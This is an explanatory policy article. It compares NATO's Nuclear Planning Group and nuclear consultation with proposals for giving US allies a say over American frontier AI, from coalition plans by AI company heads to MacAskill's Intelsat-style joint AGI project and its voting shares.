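# Proposals for an allied planning group on American frontier AI, and what NATO's nuclear consultation actually gave allies

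## NATO's Nuclear Planning Group and the American lead in AI

The Nuclear Planning Group (NPG) is the NATO committee in which allied defence ministers discuss the alliance's nuclear weapons, most of them American. NATO set it up in December 1966 to give members without nuclear weapons some part in planning for weapons that the United States might fire in their defence or over their territory. The group gave them no veto over an American launch. Since 2023 some writers, company heads and governments have asked whether US allies also need a say over advanced artificial intelligence, because a few American companies build the most capable systems and the American government can restrict which foreigners use them. Their proposals range from a forum for consultation to a joint project that allies could physically shut down.

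### Why non-nuclear allies wanted a voice

The United States committed nuclear weapons to NATO in July 1953, and the first warheads reached Europe in September 1954, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023). In a seminar abstract published by the University of Oslo, the historian Timothy Andrews Sayle writes that American officials released only limited information about the weapons to the allies in the 1950s, and gradually realised that this secrecy was causing much of the friction in the alliance. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, eventually decided that giving the allies "a nuclear education" was in Washington's own interests.

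European allies complained of being uninformed, and they also doubted that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed that Soviet missiles could threaten the American homeland. Van Hooft (2026), in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*, explains that Europeans then had good reason to ask whether a US president would risk American survival for theirs. Hughes (1966), the State Department's intelligence chief, reported the same worry about whether the United States would risk its cities for Europe in *The Special Committee*, a secret memo since declassified. Hughes added that the new American strategy of "flexible response" had made the worry worse. Under it, NATO would rely more on conventional forces before using nuclear ones, and many Europeans took this as a sign of growing reluctance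 to use nuclear weapons at all. Hughes also listed status as a motive, alongside security.

West Germany had the most at stake. It had formally promised not to make nuclear weapons, it sat on the front line, and an exchange of short-range nuclear weapons in Central Europe would have devastated it. Yet it had very little say in when and where anyone would use them.

According to the memo, by September 1966 the Berlin crisis had passed, a Soviet attack seemed remote, and most European members had stopped pressing for a voice in nuclear decisions. Britain and France had their own bombs. Italy, on Hughes's account, mainly wanted to avoid being left out of an important committee. Only West Germany still pushed, and it had asked for a "hardware solution", meaning joint ownership of some of the missiles. The best-known version, the Multilateral Force, would have let Germans help decide on the use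 of a small part of the alliance's strategic force while the United States kept its veto. When that plan stalled, Hughes judged that a permanent committee might well be enough to satisfy Bonn.

### What the NPG is

In May 1965, McNamara proposed the committee that became the Nuclear Planning Group (NPG). The NPG first met in Washington on 6–7 April 1967, with seven member countries. The United States, the United Kingdom, Italy and West Germany had permanent seats, and other eligible allies took turns in the remaining three for a year at a time. NATO ended the rotation in 1979, and every member now belongs except France, which chooses to stay out.

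*Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)*, NATO's own description of the group, lists its agenda as nuclear policy and doctrine, planning, exercises, the forces and where they are stationed, and the safety of the weapons. Defence ministers usually attend, and they decide by consensus. A staff group of national delegates prepares their work, and the United States chairs a High Level Group of senior officials from allied capitals that advises them. Little of this work is made public. After the June 2026 session, NATO (2026) announced that ministers had agreed to keep modernising the alliance's nuclear capabilities and to strengthen its planning capacity, but the announcement included very little about what any of them had argued for.

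NATO also states that allies keep "political control" of all aspects of its nuclear deterrence at all times. But the consensus rule covers decisions within the NPG, not orders to fire American weapons. The Congressional Research Service states that the president alone can authorise the use of American nuclear weapons, without the agreement of Congress or the generals. It quotes the Defense Department as saying that the president "may consult" allies, depending on the crisis. Some analysts estimate that with missiles already in flight, a president would have less than ten minutes to decide, which is hardly enough time to consult NATO's capitals. A war that grew out of a conflict in Europe could leave more time.

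Under nuclear sharing, the United States stations nuclear bombs in Europe, and several allies go beyond consultation by providing aircraft and trained crews to deliver them in a war. NATO describes American control and custody of the bombs as "absolute". The Bulletin counted six further members, among them Poland and Denmark, that support the mission with conventional air forces. Rühle (2026) argues in *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence* that allies have taken on these jobs partly to share the risk and partly to gain a say. It is harder to establish whether that say has changed what Washington does than to establish which allies are consulted.

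### Five levels of say

People who call for allies to have "a say" can mean very different things. Most of these meanings fall into five levels, and NATO or another American alliance has tried each level in its nuclear arrangements.

- Access means that an ally can use the thing. Nuclear sharing is the example: allied pilots train to carry American bombs, which they would receive only if the president released them.
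- Information means that the leading power tells allies what it has and what it intends. At Athens in May 1962, NATO ministers set up special procedures for exchanging information about the role of nuclear weapons in the alliance's defence. NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group*, an anniversary volume of documents, reprints the communiqué.
- Consultation means that allies give their views before a decision that the leading power still makes alone. In the Washington Declaration of April 2023 the United States promised to make every effort to consult South Korea before using nuclear weapons in a Korean war. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) reads this as political reassurance; the United States has no legal duty to consult.
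- Joint planning means that officials from both sides prepare for a decision together, ahead of time. The same declaration created a US–South Korean Nuclear Consultative Group and promised "joint execution and planning", in the words of South Korea's Office of the President's *Korea and the U.S. adopt joint declaration, form Nuclear Consultative Group*. In practice this means planning how South Korea's conventional forces would support an American nuclear operation.
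- Consent means that a decision cannot lawfully or physically go ahead without an ally's agreement. In the 1960s the short-range nuclear weapons on West German soil were under "two-key" control, so that firing one took both governments. Hughes counted this as a real German part in deciding where and when to use them.

An ally can have one level of involvement without another. It may fly the aircraft, for example, but have no influence over the targets. In 1966 West Germany held a key to the short-range weapons on its own soil but had almost no say over the long-range American missiles its defence depended on. The NPG mostly offers the middle of the scale. Van Hooft lists insight into American planning and targeting, and the ability to consult.

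### Frontier AI and the companies that build it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, though some authors use the term more narrowly. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reserves it for highly capable models that could threaten public safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do essentially all the economically useful work that people can do. Definitions vary, and a common one requires human-level ability at every cognitive task. Many people in the industry expected AI of that kind before 2030, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), and forecasts since then have, if anything, moved earlier.

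Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. This is one place where the nuclear comparison is weaker, because a thief can make more copies of stolen weights but not of a stolen bomb. Hatz cites work by Sastry and colleagues that makes the related point that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

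Private companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the leading American models and sell them to the public and to businesses. Washington controls these models mainly by deciding who may use them. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes an "ad-hoc licensing regime" in which the government has restricted exports of some models, pushed OpenAI into a staggered release of another, and left the Commerce Department free to withdraw foreign access again. In June 2026, allies lost access to Anthropic's most cyber-capable models for 18 days when export controls led to a worldwide shutdown.

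By the middle of 2026 the newest of those models could find and exploit security flaws better than most human specialists, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit*. In a government test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since. Early access matters to defence ministries because attackers can use such models to break into systems, and defenders can use them to find and repair the flaws first. Initially, only a few countries besides the United States, including the UK, could even run evaluations of Mythos.

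This most affects middle powers such as the UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Germany and France, which do not lead in frontier AI but have money, skills or a place in the supply chain. A place in the supply chain can be valuable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that many steps in making AI hardware depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But owning a step in the chain does not give a country a frontier model. An article in Lawfare concludes that Europe cannot reach the frontier because of the capital, energy and research required, but that its economies and armed forces need the technology.

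Allies' dependence on American AI differs in kind from their dependence on American nuclear weapons in the 1960s. West Germany relied on an American promise to act in an emergency that might never come, whereas a government or bank that runs on an American model relies on it every working day and will know within minutes if it loses access. Some allies are already hedging. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments would work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't".

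### What "an American AGI effort" could mean

Several rival American companies are currently trying to build AGI, though proposals for giving allies a say often treat their work as a single project. Allies can bargain with Washington over its rules or deal with a company directly. In July 2026 the European Commission was trying both. It was talking to Anthropic about joining Project Glasswing, the company's programme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos, while an EU delegation in the United States worked out terms for a dialogue with the American government. A deal with the company is less useful if the Commerce Department can override it.

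A second possibility is federal control, in which the companies would keep building AI but officials would decide what they train, what they release and to whom. The US government has not taken this step, though its interventions in 2026 moved partway toward it. Federal control would bring AI closest to the conditions under which the NPG works, because allies would deal with a single government that makes the decisions and could share secrets with them through existing channels.

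The United States could also merge the work into one national project, like the Manhattan Project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends that such a project have a board that approves fixed limits on how much authority AI systems may hold as they speed up research. An ally could have a say through a seat on that board, its own engineers on site, or a copy of the finished model weights. A requirement for allied consent would also be physically easier to arrange if the work were done at a few sites that could be locked. But a national project would also have the strongest reasons for secrecy and the least obvious need for foreign partners.

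The value of consultation therefore depends on who owns the model. Defence ministers could sensibly consult about releasing a model owned by a government project. If a private company owns the model, their discussion matters only to the extent that Washington controls the release, which it has so far done case by case.

### Three positions

Supporters of consultation want a US-led coalition of democracies in which members share information and Washington hears allied views but makes the final decision. In an early design, the Hoover Institution (2024) proposed a small "Coalition for AI Defense" inside a larger circle of producers and suppliers.

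Supporters of shared control want a joint AGI project in which allies have votes, and sometimes the means to enforce them. *My favourite version of an international AGI project* borrows its structure from Intelsat, the international satellite consortium of the 1960s. Forethought, a research organisation, discusses kill switches that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States cut off their access to AI.

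The remaining position is that allies should not rely on an American project at all. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, argues that European allies must be able to use advanced AI in defence without the United States, and that this means building an entire AI ecosystem of their own.

Explicit appeals to the NPG are rare in this debate. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The recurring precedents are the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the physics laboratory CERN and the failed Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Neither NATO nor the NPG comes up in the discussion. This is decent evidence, but the search terms Hatz lists include "arms control" and "nonproliferation" and nothing about alliances, so the review could have missed a paper on allied consultation. Even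 so, if anyone has published a detailed proposal for an NPG for AI, with members, an agenda and rules about what Washington must bring to the group, it has attracted little notice.

General calls for countries to act together are easier to find. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). A month later Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to help middle powers cooperate. Writers who draw on nuclear history mostly take lessons about rivals or the whole world, such as how to deter an enemy, inspect one, or stop a technology from spreading. Even the Lawfare article, which is about Europe's dependence on an ally's technology, borrows the idea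 of latency, the ability to build a weapon without having built it. The NPG instead dealt with how much the strongest member of an alliance would let its allies see and influence.

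## The case for consultation: a US-led coalition in which Washington decides

Many people who want allies involved in American AI also want the United States to keep the final say over it. Under their plans, democracies would help Washington with chips, security and common rules in return for access to the best models. NATO has handled nuclear weapons in roughly this way since 1966, though supporters of these plans rarely mention it.

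### Nobody has drawn up an NPG for AI

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for an AI body modelled on the NPG or the US–South Korean Nuclear Consultative Group, though some ministry may have an unpublished one.

Writers on AI borrow other parts of nuclear history. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes an inspection agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and a chip agreement modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the agreement, countries without certified regulation of frontier AI could not import advanced chips. Belfield also gives allies a special place in a joint "megaproject" for training models, which goes well beyond consultation.

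Governments have already copied the NPG once. The Korean group follows its model, according to Kim (2025). It meets twice a year at the level of assistant secretaries, and its agenda covers nuclear planning, rules for sharing information, exercises that combine conventional and nuclear forces, and communication between the two governments in a crisis. According to NATO, its own nuclear consultation began with two bodies, a Nuclear Defence Affairs Committee open to every member and the smaller NPG, which did the detailed work. Either arrangement would be an obvious starting point for an AI version.

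Timing is the most likely reason that nobody has done so. Before June 2026, Washington restricted chip exports but did not decide which allies could use a finished American model, so allied ministers had no such decision to comment on. The best-known coalition proposals date from 2024 or from the weeks around the June export order, and they are mostly about who joins and what the members trade with one another.

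### Aschenbrenner's wartime alliance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In its chapter *The Project*, he predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge into it more or less voluntarily, perhaps through defence contracts, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Their goal would be superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans.

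Aschenbrenner proposes two rings of countries around this project, with an inner ring of democracies that would develop superintelligence together in a tight alliance. It would include Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their place in the chip supply chain, and NATO and other core democratic allies for their industry. The members would contribute talent and resources, and together they would control the whole supply chain. They would coordinate closely on safety and military problems and, Aschenbrenner writes, provide "helpful checks and balances" on how anyone used superintelligence.

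The outer ring is for everyone else, including non-democracies. The alliance would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them and promise not to use it offensively against them. In exchange, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept limits on applications that could also have military uses. Aschenbrenner compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries.

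Aschenbrenner compares the inner ring to the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their work on the atomic bomb. In his summary, neither country would use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without mutual consent, which gave each a veto over its use against third parties. On a literal reading, Britain and perhaps Japan and South Korea would get a power over American superintelligence that the NPG has never given any ally over American nuclear weapons.

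Aschenbrenner probably does not mean this literally. He says only that the alliance "might look like" the Quebec Agreement, he expects all the large data centres to be in the United States, and he rests much of his case for a government project on the need for one sane chain of command. An ally with no data centre and no place in that chain could object to a decision but could not stop it. Aschenbrenner does not explain how the checks and balances would work, and he concedes that hardly anyone has tried to figure it out.

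The alliance has not formed yet. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) checked the essay's forecasts as of 21 May 2026 and found that most of those about technology and infrastructure were on track or had already come true. The political forecasts had mostly seen no progress. The companies had not merged, and the democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition. Some of the deadlines run to 2027 and 2028, so it is a little early to call those forecasts wrong.

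### Altman's coalition of the like-minded

In a July 2024 Washington Post op-ed, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a much looser arrangement, a US-led coalition of "like-minded countries" that he did not list. He also called for the global south to have a role in setting safety norms and for a continuing dialogue with China.

Most of Altman's four-point plan is for Americans to carry out. They should protect model weights from theft, build data centres and power plants, and set a policy on exports and foreign investment. In an interview with Axios (2024) about the op-ed, Altman complained that American governments were not treating AI urgently enough. Other countries appear in the plan chiefly as places that want data centres. They could host them under rules about which chips, training data and code each site may hold, and some code might be too sensitive to leave the United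 States.

In return they would get access to American AI, including open-source models for their own developers. Altman also suggested an investment fund to help countries expand their computing capacity if they committed to "democratic AI protocols", but he does not specify who would write those protocols. In the op-ed, he acknowledges that countries would be easier to recruit because the United States has the lead and everyone wants access.

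Altman offered several models for an international body, including the IAEA and a network linking the AI safety institutes of countries such as Britain and Japan. The most interesting is ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names and addresses. The US government set it up in 1998, and it is now an independent non-profit with representatives from around the world, so there is at least one case in which Washington gave up control of a global technology. Altman did not say whether AI should follow the same path, and he treated the choice of a decision-making body as less pressing than keeping the lead.

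### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, named the idea in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which proposed an "entente" of democracies. Howell (2026), in *Pax Silica*, quotes the proposal's premise that it is "very important that democracies have the upper hand" when powerful AI arrives. The entente would secure its own supply of chips, slow its adversaries' access to them, and use the resulting lead to gain military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to a growing circle of countries that supported it. According to Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the American research organisation RAND adopted the term. Tegmark thinks the whole strategy works against American security interests.

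Allies in the entente are mostly suppliers and beneficiaries. Amodei said little about how they would settle a disagreement with Washington, or who would decide which countries counted as friends. Howell, a hostile critic who sees the essay as the thinking behind the American-led supply-chain alliance Pax Silica, worries that Washington could turn such a bloc against any country that defied it, "from, say, South Africa to Spain". Spain is a NATO member, so the worry applies to allies too.

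Amodei returned to the subject in much more detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He argues that American trade policy should not treat AI as one more product to spread around the world, because AI will reshape strategy at least as much as nuclear weapons did. He therefore proposes that democracies form a global coalition and make membership steadily more attractive and staying outside less so. Countries that already share the coalition's values would join first, and others could join once they met its standards.

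The members would have quite heavy duties:

- They would share chips and chip-making equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries, which means matching and tightening the export controls that Washington already has.
- They would bring their rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks into line, so that a company could meet compatible standards everywhere.
- They would refuse to use AI for repression and would adopt safeguards at home, such as limits on autonomous weapons.

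In exchange, allies would get a share in the supply chain and mutual defence. Amodei's list for defence includes cyberdefence, drones, classified computing capacity and shared intelligence that AI helps to collect. Medical regulators could approve drugs faster by working together, and finance ministries could coordinate if AI caused mass unemployment. The list includes no explicit promise that allies may use the frontier models, and access to those models turned out to be their main worry that same month.

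In its one sentence on who decides, the essay proposes that members coordinate as sovereign states, each keeping "full authority over its own affairs". This protects Canada or Japan from American orders, but it equally protects Washington from theirs, since on any ordinary reading the release, restriction or withdrawal of a model built in California is an American affair.

Amodei is much more careful about power inside the United States. He thinks the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but only because of four named risks, and with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He also thinks neither governments nor companies can safely hold this technology without checks on them. An American company would therefore have some defence against an arbitrary order, but the essay mentions none for an allied government whose hospitals or banks depended on the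 same model. Jordan Ryan makes a related objection in the Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, which is that Amodei keeps invoking nuclear weapons, yet the institutions the nuclear age produced largely disappear from his argument once it turns international.

### The lunch at Evian

Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put their ideas to the G7 leaders on 17 June 2026 at a closed-door working lunch on the last day of the summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. About a dozen technology executives attended, and Donald Trump brought the secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce. The timing was awkward for Amodei, who was asking the US government to lead the world on AI five days after its June export order had taken Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline.

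CNBC's anonymous sources, cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, agreed that Amodei and Hassabis both called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards. One source said Amodei wanted the countries to cooperate on structured access to frontier models, which the June essay had left out, and on a trade in chips and components that excluded China. Amodei also wanted them to work together on the dangers of AI in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence.

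In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Tom Wheeler reports that Hassabis asked for a standards body led by the United States that would "ideally" work in "close cooperation" with other democracies. Hassabis thus treats American leadership as fixed but only hopes for allied cooperation.

Altman wanted an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing, provide impartial expert analysis of what models can do and how dangerous they are, and give countries a place to cooperate. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters afterwards that the United States would lead the process. In Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*, he describes common standards as a pathway for other countries to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models".

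Two weeks later Altman repeated the offer in the Financial Times and made the exchange more explicit. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would bring together government representatives, independent technical experts and others. It would make the technology available to the countries and companies that took part and followed the rules, and it could restrain the AI companies when commercial pressure pushed them to race. Of all these proposals, this one comes closest to a consultative body, because other governments would be represented while the forum worked out its standards. But they would be discussing how to test models, and Altman did not suggest that Washington should consult the forum before cutting off anyone's access.

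It is less clear how the governments responded. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead a coalition, according to two people who spoke to CNBC. Lehane said other leaders had acknowledged the same about standards, but he works for one of the companies making the pitch. The lunch produced no binding commitments. Wheeler points out that the companies also had a commercial reason to want a deal, since they would much rather meet one set of rules than a different set in every country.

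### Trusted partners

The governments at Evian had a more immediate problem. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), so their countries had had the models for only three days before the restriction. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*, a Reuters report by Rose, Rinke and Payne, cited three diplomatic sources on a proposed way round it. At the opening dinner on Monday 15 June, the report said the next day, representatives of several G7 countries raised with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, the idea that Washington would let selected "trusted partners" outside the United States use advanced models from firms such as Anthropic.

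A source in the version of the report carried by GMA Network said the partners might be countries or companies. G7 countries would use the models to strengthen their cyberdefences against rivals such as China. A White House official described only a very informal kind of consultation, saying that Trump's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and was still working on its security concerns about Anthropic's model.

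Emmanuel Macron led the talks with the other leaders and the executives and planned to push for European access, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, hoped for "intensive co-ordination" with the Americans and thought all countries should benefit from these technologies, but he also said Europe had to catch up. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that because Europe and the United States use each other's technology and have connected financial systems, it is in both sides' interest that people and companies can safely use the best models.

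The summit ended with the scheme still under discussion. Diplomats called the talks on sharing models "delicate and evolving", according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). In their joint statement, the leaders promised closer coordination on AI and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, as techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported. This could lead to useful joint work, but it creates no rights, and the G7 has no formal powers to create any.

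Trusted-partner status provides only access, the lowest level on the five-level scale. Partners could use the model, and Washington would decide who qualified. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026) describes the idea as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure, which seems fair. It would have met the allies' most urgent need, and Washington would have given up very little control.

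The name also causes confusion because the United States has a separate trusted-partner programme, set up under a presidential order, EO 14409, that gives companies advanced models before public release. The Federation of American Scientists noted in a proposal that trusted-partner status has no established criteria, so nobody can properly assess whether an organisation qualifies. The Information reported the same uncertainty in *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. If American companies cannot tell how to get onto Washington's list, a foreign government would have reason to ask for written criteria before relying on a similar one.

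### Why leave the decision with Washington?

One reason to leave the decisions to Washington is speed. Aschenbrenner imagines a year in which the people running the project must decide whether ambiguous safety tests justify delaying the next training run by three months, while intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead with it. He thinks ordinary regulation could not keep up, and that managing the situation would be closer to fighting a war. If ten allies each had a veto, any one of them could hold up the decision, perhaps for reasons unrelated to AI.

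An ally's veto can stop the release of a model, but it can also keep a model running after it has turned out to be dangerous. Under consultation, the leading power can set a deadline, hear everyone and then act. This argument is strong for emergencies but much weaker for routine releases, which companies plan well in advance, leaving plenty of time to consult ten governments.

Secrecy is another reason. Aschenbrenner's main fear is that spies will steal the weights, and protecting them would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff and work in secure rooms. Each additional government with a copy gives spies another place to steal it. Allies can still be consulted without a copy, using test results and a classified briefing to comment on a planned release. NATO early on paired an open committee with a small working one, which shows how an alliance can keep the details among a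 few members.

An ally's opinion is worth more if the ally can check what the Americans tell it. Britain can do this to some extent because its AI Security Institute tests new models from American companies before release, but even this depended on Washington. The Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to stop sharing unreleased models with the institute, and had reversed itself by October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. Britain had no body in which to contest the request when it came, although one could take the reversal as a sign that the informal approach works.

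Supporters can also say that their plan is the one Washington might accept. A president would have to agree to any plan that took decisions away from the office, and would give up much less by joining a US-led forum. After the Evian lunch, Trump called the meeting "excellent" and boasted that America was leading the world in AI. The US government can also offer things that no company can match. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, expertise in cybersecurity and in biological and nuclear defence, and secure computing facilities among them. An ally that Washington consulted might benefit from these.

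Washington needs the allies for their hardware. Zelikow and colleagues argued in the 2024 Hoover Institution paper that Chinese models such as Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 were already impressive, so skill at building models was widespread, and computing power might be what separated the leaders from the rest. If so, the American lead depends partly on countries such as Japan and South Korea, which help make the chips and have to go along with the export controls. Supporters of a coalition see a fair trade in which allies keep the supply chain closed to rivals and the United States shares what the chain produces.

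Precedent also suggests that allies value consultation. They have stayed in the NPG for almost sixty years, and South Korea pushed for a similar arrangement, which it got in 2023. This doesn't show how far the NPG has changed American decisions, but consultation can also help the leading power. The Carnegie Endowment argues that Seoul should have a say in whether the United States uses nuclear weapons on or around the peninsula, and that Washington cannot make an informed decision without knowing what Seoul prefers. The argument applies quite well to AI, since a French or Japanese regulator will know which of its country's banks and power companies run on an American model, and the Commerce Department probably will not.

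Aschenbrenner uses the early history of the atomic bomb to show how slowly governments move, but it also supports the case for consulting allies. In March 1941 the British government correctly concluded, before Washington did, that an atomic bomb was coming. Nobody in Washington was obliged to read the British report, and the American committee in charge of the subject ignored it for months. The full-scale American effort started only in December.

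### Access without a hearing

The proposals offer little protection against this kind of neglect. The table compares what each would require of allies and what allies would get in return. "Not stated" means the proposal leaves the point open.

| Proposal | Members | Allies give | Allies receive | Level of say | Who settles a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, 2024 | UK, Japan, South Korea, NATO and other core democracies | Talent, resources, chip supply chain | A part in the project, coordination on safety and defence | Joint planning, or consent on a literal reading of Quebec | Not stated |
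| Altman, July 2024 | "Like-minded countries" | Commitment to democratic AI protocols | Models, possible help with computing capacity | Access | Not stated |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Democracies | Chip controls, support for the strategy | Protection, a share of the benefits | Access | Not stated |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Democracies first, then others that meet the standards | Chip controls, matching rules, limits on repression | Chips, mutual defence, shared intelligence | Information, some joint planning on defence | Each state decides its own affairs |
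| Hassabis, June 2026 | The US and other democracies | Cooperation on standards | Common standards | Consultation on standards at most | Not stated, but the US leads |
| Altman, June–July 2026 | Countries and companies that follow the rules | Compliance with the standards | Access, expert analysis of risks | Access, consultation on standards | Not stated |
| Trusted partners, June 2026 | Selected countries or companies | Not settled at the summit | Use of restricted models | Access | In practice, Washington |

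The proposals are weakest in the last column. Most promise access, common standards or both, but none has a procedure for allies to be heard before Washington acts. The American promise to South Korea is much more specific, because it names the decision it covers, the use of nuclear weapons in a Korean war. The Carnegie Endowment reads it as adding a step to the conference in which the president would decide, so that Seoul's preference would reach the White House before the decision. Washington could still overrule Seoul, but it has promised to try to hear Seoul first.

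Conditional access makes the gap more serious. If access depends on following the rules, someone has to judge whether each country is following them. Neither Altman nor Lehane said who. In the summer of 2026, the US Commerce Department held the power to withhold a model, and an ally that disagreed with its judgement could complain to the official who had made it.

Supporters can reasonably answer part of this by pointing out that op-eds and lunches don't need the detail of a treaty, and that the details of an institution usually come after the principle. The NPG itself first met almost two years after McNamara proposed its forerunner. A coalition that began with test standards and shared access might develop a consultation procedure once governments were used to working together. But it might not, because allies that had already joined would have less to bargain with.

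Wheeler, replying at Brookings, accepts the executives' offer with two changes. Wheeler wants governments and civil society to help the companies write the standards, and wants the standards to be enforceable because a voluntary standard is only a suggestion. The standards should also cover company behavior as well as technical testing, in Wheeler's view, including whether companies let outside developers connect to their models and get the computing power they need.

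Wheeler's two precedents are the Financial Action Task Force and Basel III. The G7 founded the task force in 1989 to set rules against money laundering, and a country that ignores them risks being blacklisted, which hurts it in financial markets. Basel III is the set of bank capital rules that followed the 2008 crisis, and national regulators enforce it. (Wheeler credits the G7 with creating the Basel Committee after the crisis. Central bankers had founded it in 1974, but this mistake doesn't affect the point about enforcement.) AI would be harder to police than banking. Inspectors can visit an aircraft factory or a uranium plant, as SiliconANGLE notes, but outsiders see very little of how a company trains a model inside its data centres.

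These amendments would improve the allies' position by letting their officials help write the rules, which is consultation at least and perhaps joint planning, and by letting their regulators enforce those rules against American companies operating on their soil. The Financial Action Task Force goes a bit further, because its members, including the United States, review one another. But Wheeler's target is the power of the companies, and it was the US government that cut allies off in June 2026. A rule about how Anthropic treats its customers would not stop the Commerce Department from ordering Anthropic to stop serving them. Governments could add a rule that a member must hear the others before it withdraws their access, but neither Wheeler nor the executives at Evian proposed one.

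## The case for shared control: a joint AGI project with allied votes

Supporters of shared control want allies inside the project that builds AGI, and the boldest versions would give them enough votes to block the release of a model. The most detailed plan is "Intelsat for AGI", which the philosopher William MacAskill modelled on the satellite consortium Intelsat and published on 26 January 2026 in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*.

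He describes the plan as work in progress, from a line of research he does not intend to continue, and he expects many of the specifics to be wrong. He wrote them down anyway, including a draft treaty, so that governments would have something to start from if some event suddenly made them want a joint project. These details make the plan unusually easy to check, because most proposals on this scale don't include voting arrangements.

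### Intelsat for AGI

The project would have nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because they supply essential parts of the chip industry. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, to improve the chances that China will join later. France is not a founder either, though Macron led the talks on access at Evian. Any country could buy in afterwards, as could companies worth more than $1 trillion.

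Founders would fund the project and share its profits in proportion to their equity. Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations) without the project's approval. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt.

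Non-members that stayed below the threshold and did not attack members would count as "in good standing". They would get cheap access to some of the models, trade in AI products, some of the equity, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose AI-related trade.

### Counting the votes

The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half of it split equally and half by population. The remaining 23% would be sold in stages. Votes are proportional to equity and most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make any ordinary decision alone. MacAskill intends this because he thinks the United States would not accept less, and that the project would move faster with one government in charge of daily business.

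A major decision would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could block any major decision, because everyone else together holds only 48% of the votes. To pass one, it would need 14.7 points beyond its own 52%. If every share votes, the other eight founders could together bring the total to 67%, just above the 66.7% required. If one of the larger founders refused, Washington would also need votes from later investors.

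The requirement that two thirds of the founders approve major decisions protects allies better. With nine founders, the United States needs the support of five of the other eight to pass a major decision, so any four of them can block it. Four of them would together hold about 7.5% of the equity on average.

The protection from the votes themselves is weaker than it looks, because companies may buy equity but cannot vote. If their shares drop out of the count, the American share of the remaining votes goes up:

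| Who votes | Votes in the count | American share |
|---|---|---|
| Every shareholder | 100 | 52.0% |
| All except companies, which hold 12 points | 88 | 59.1% |
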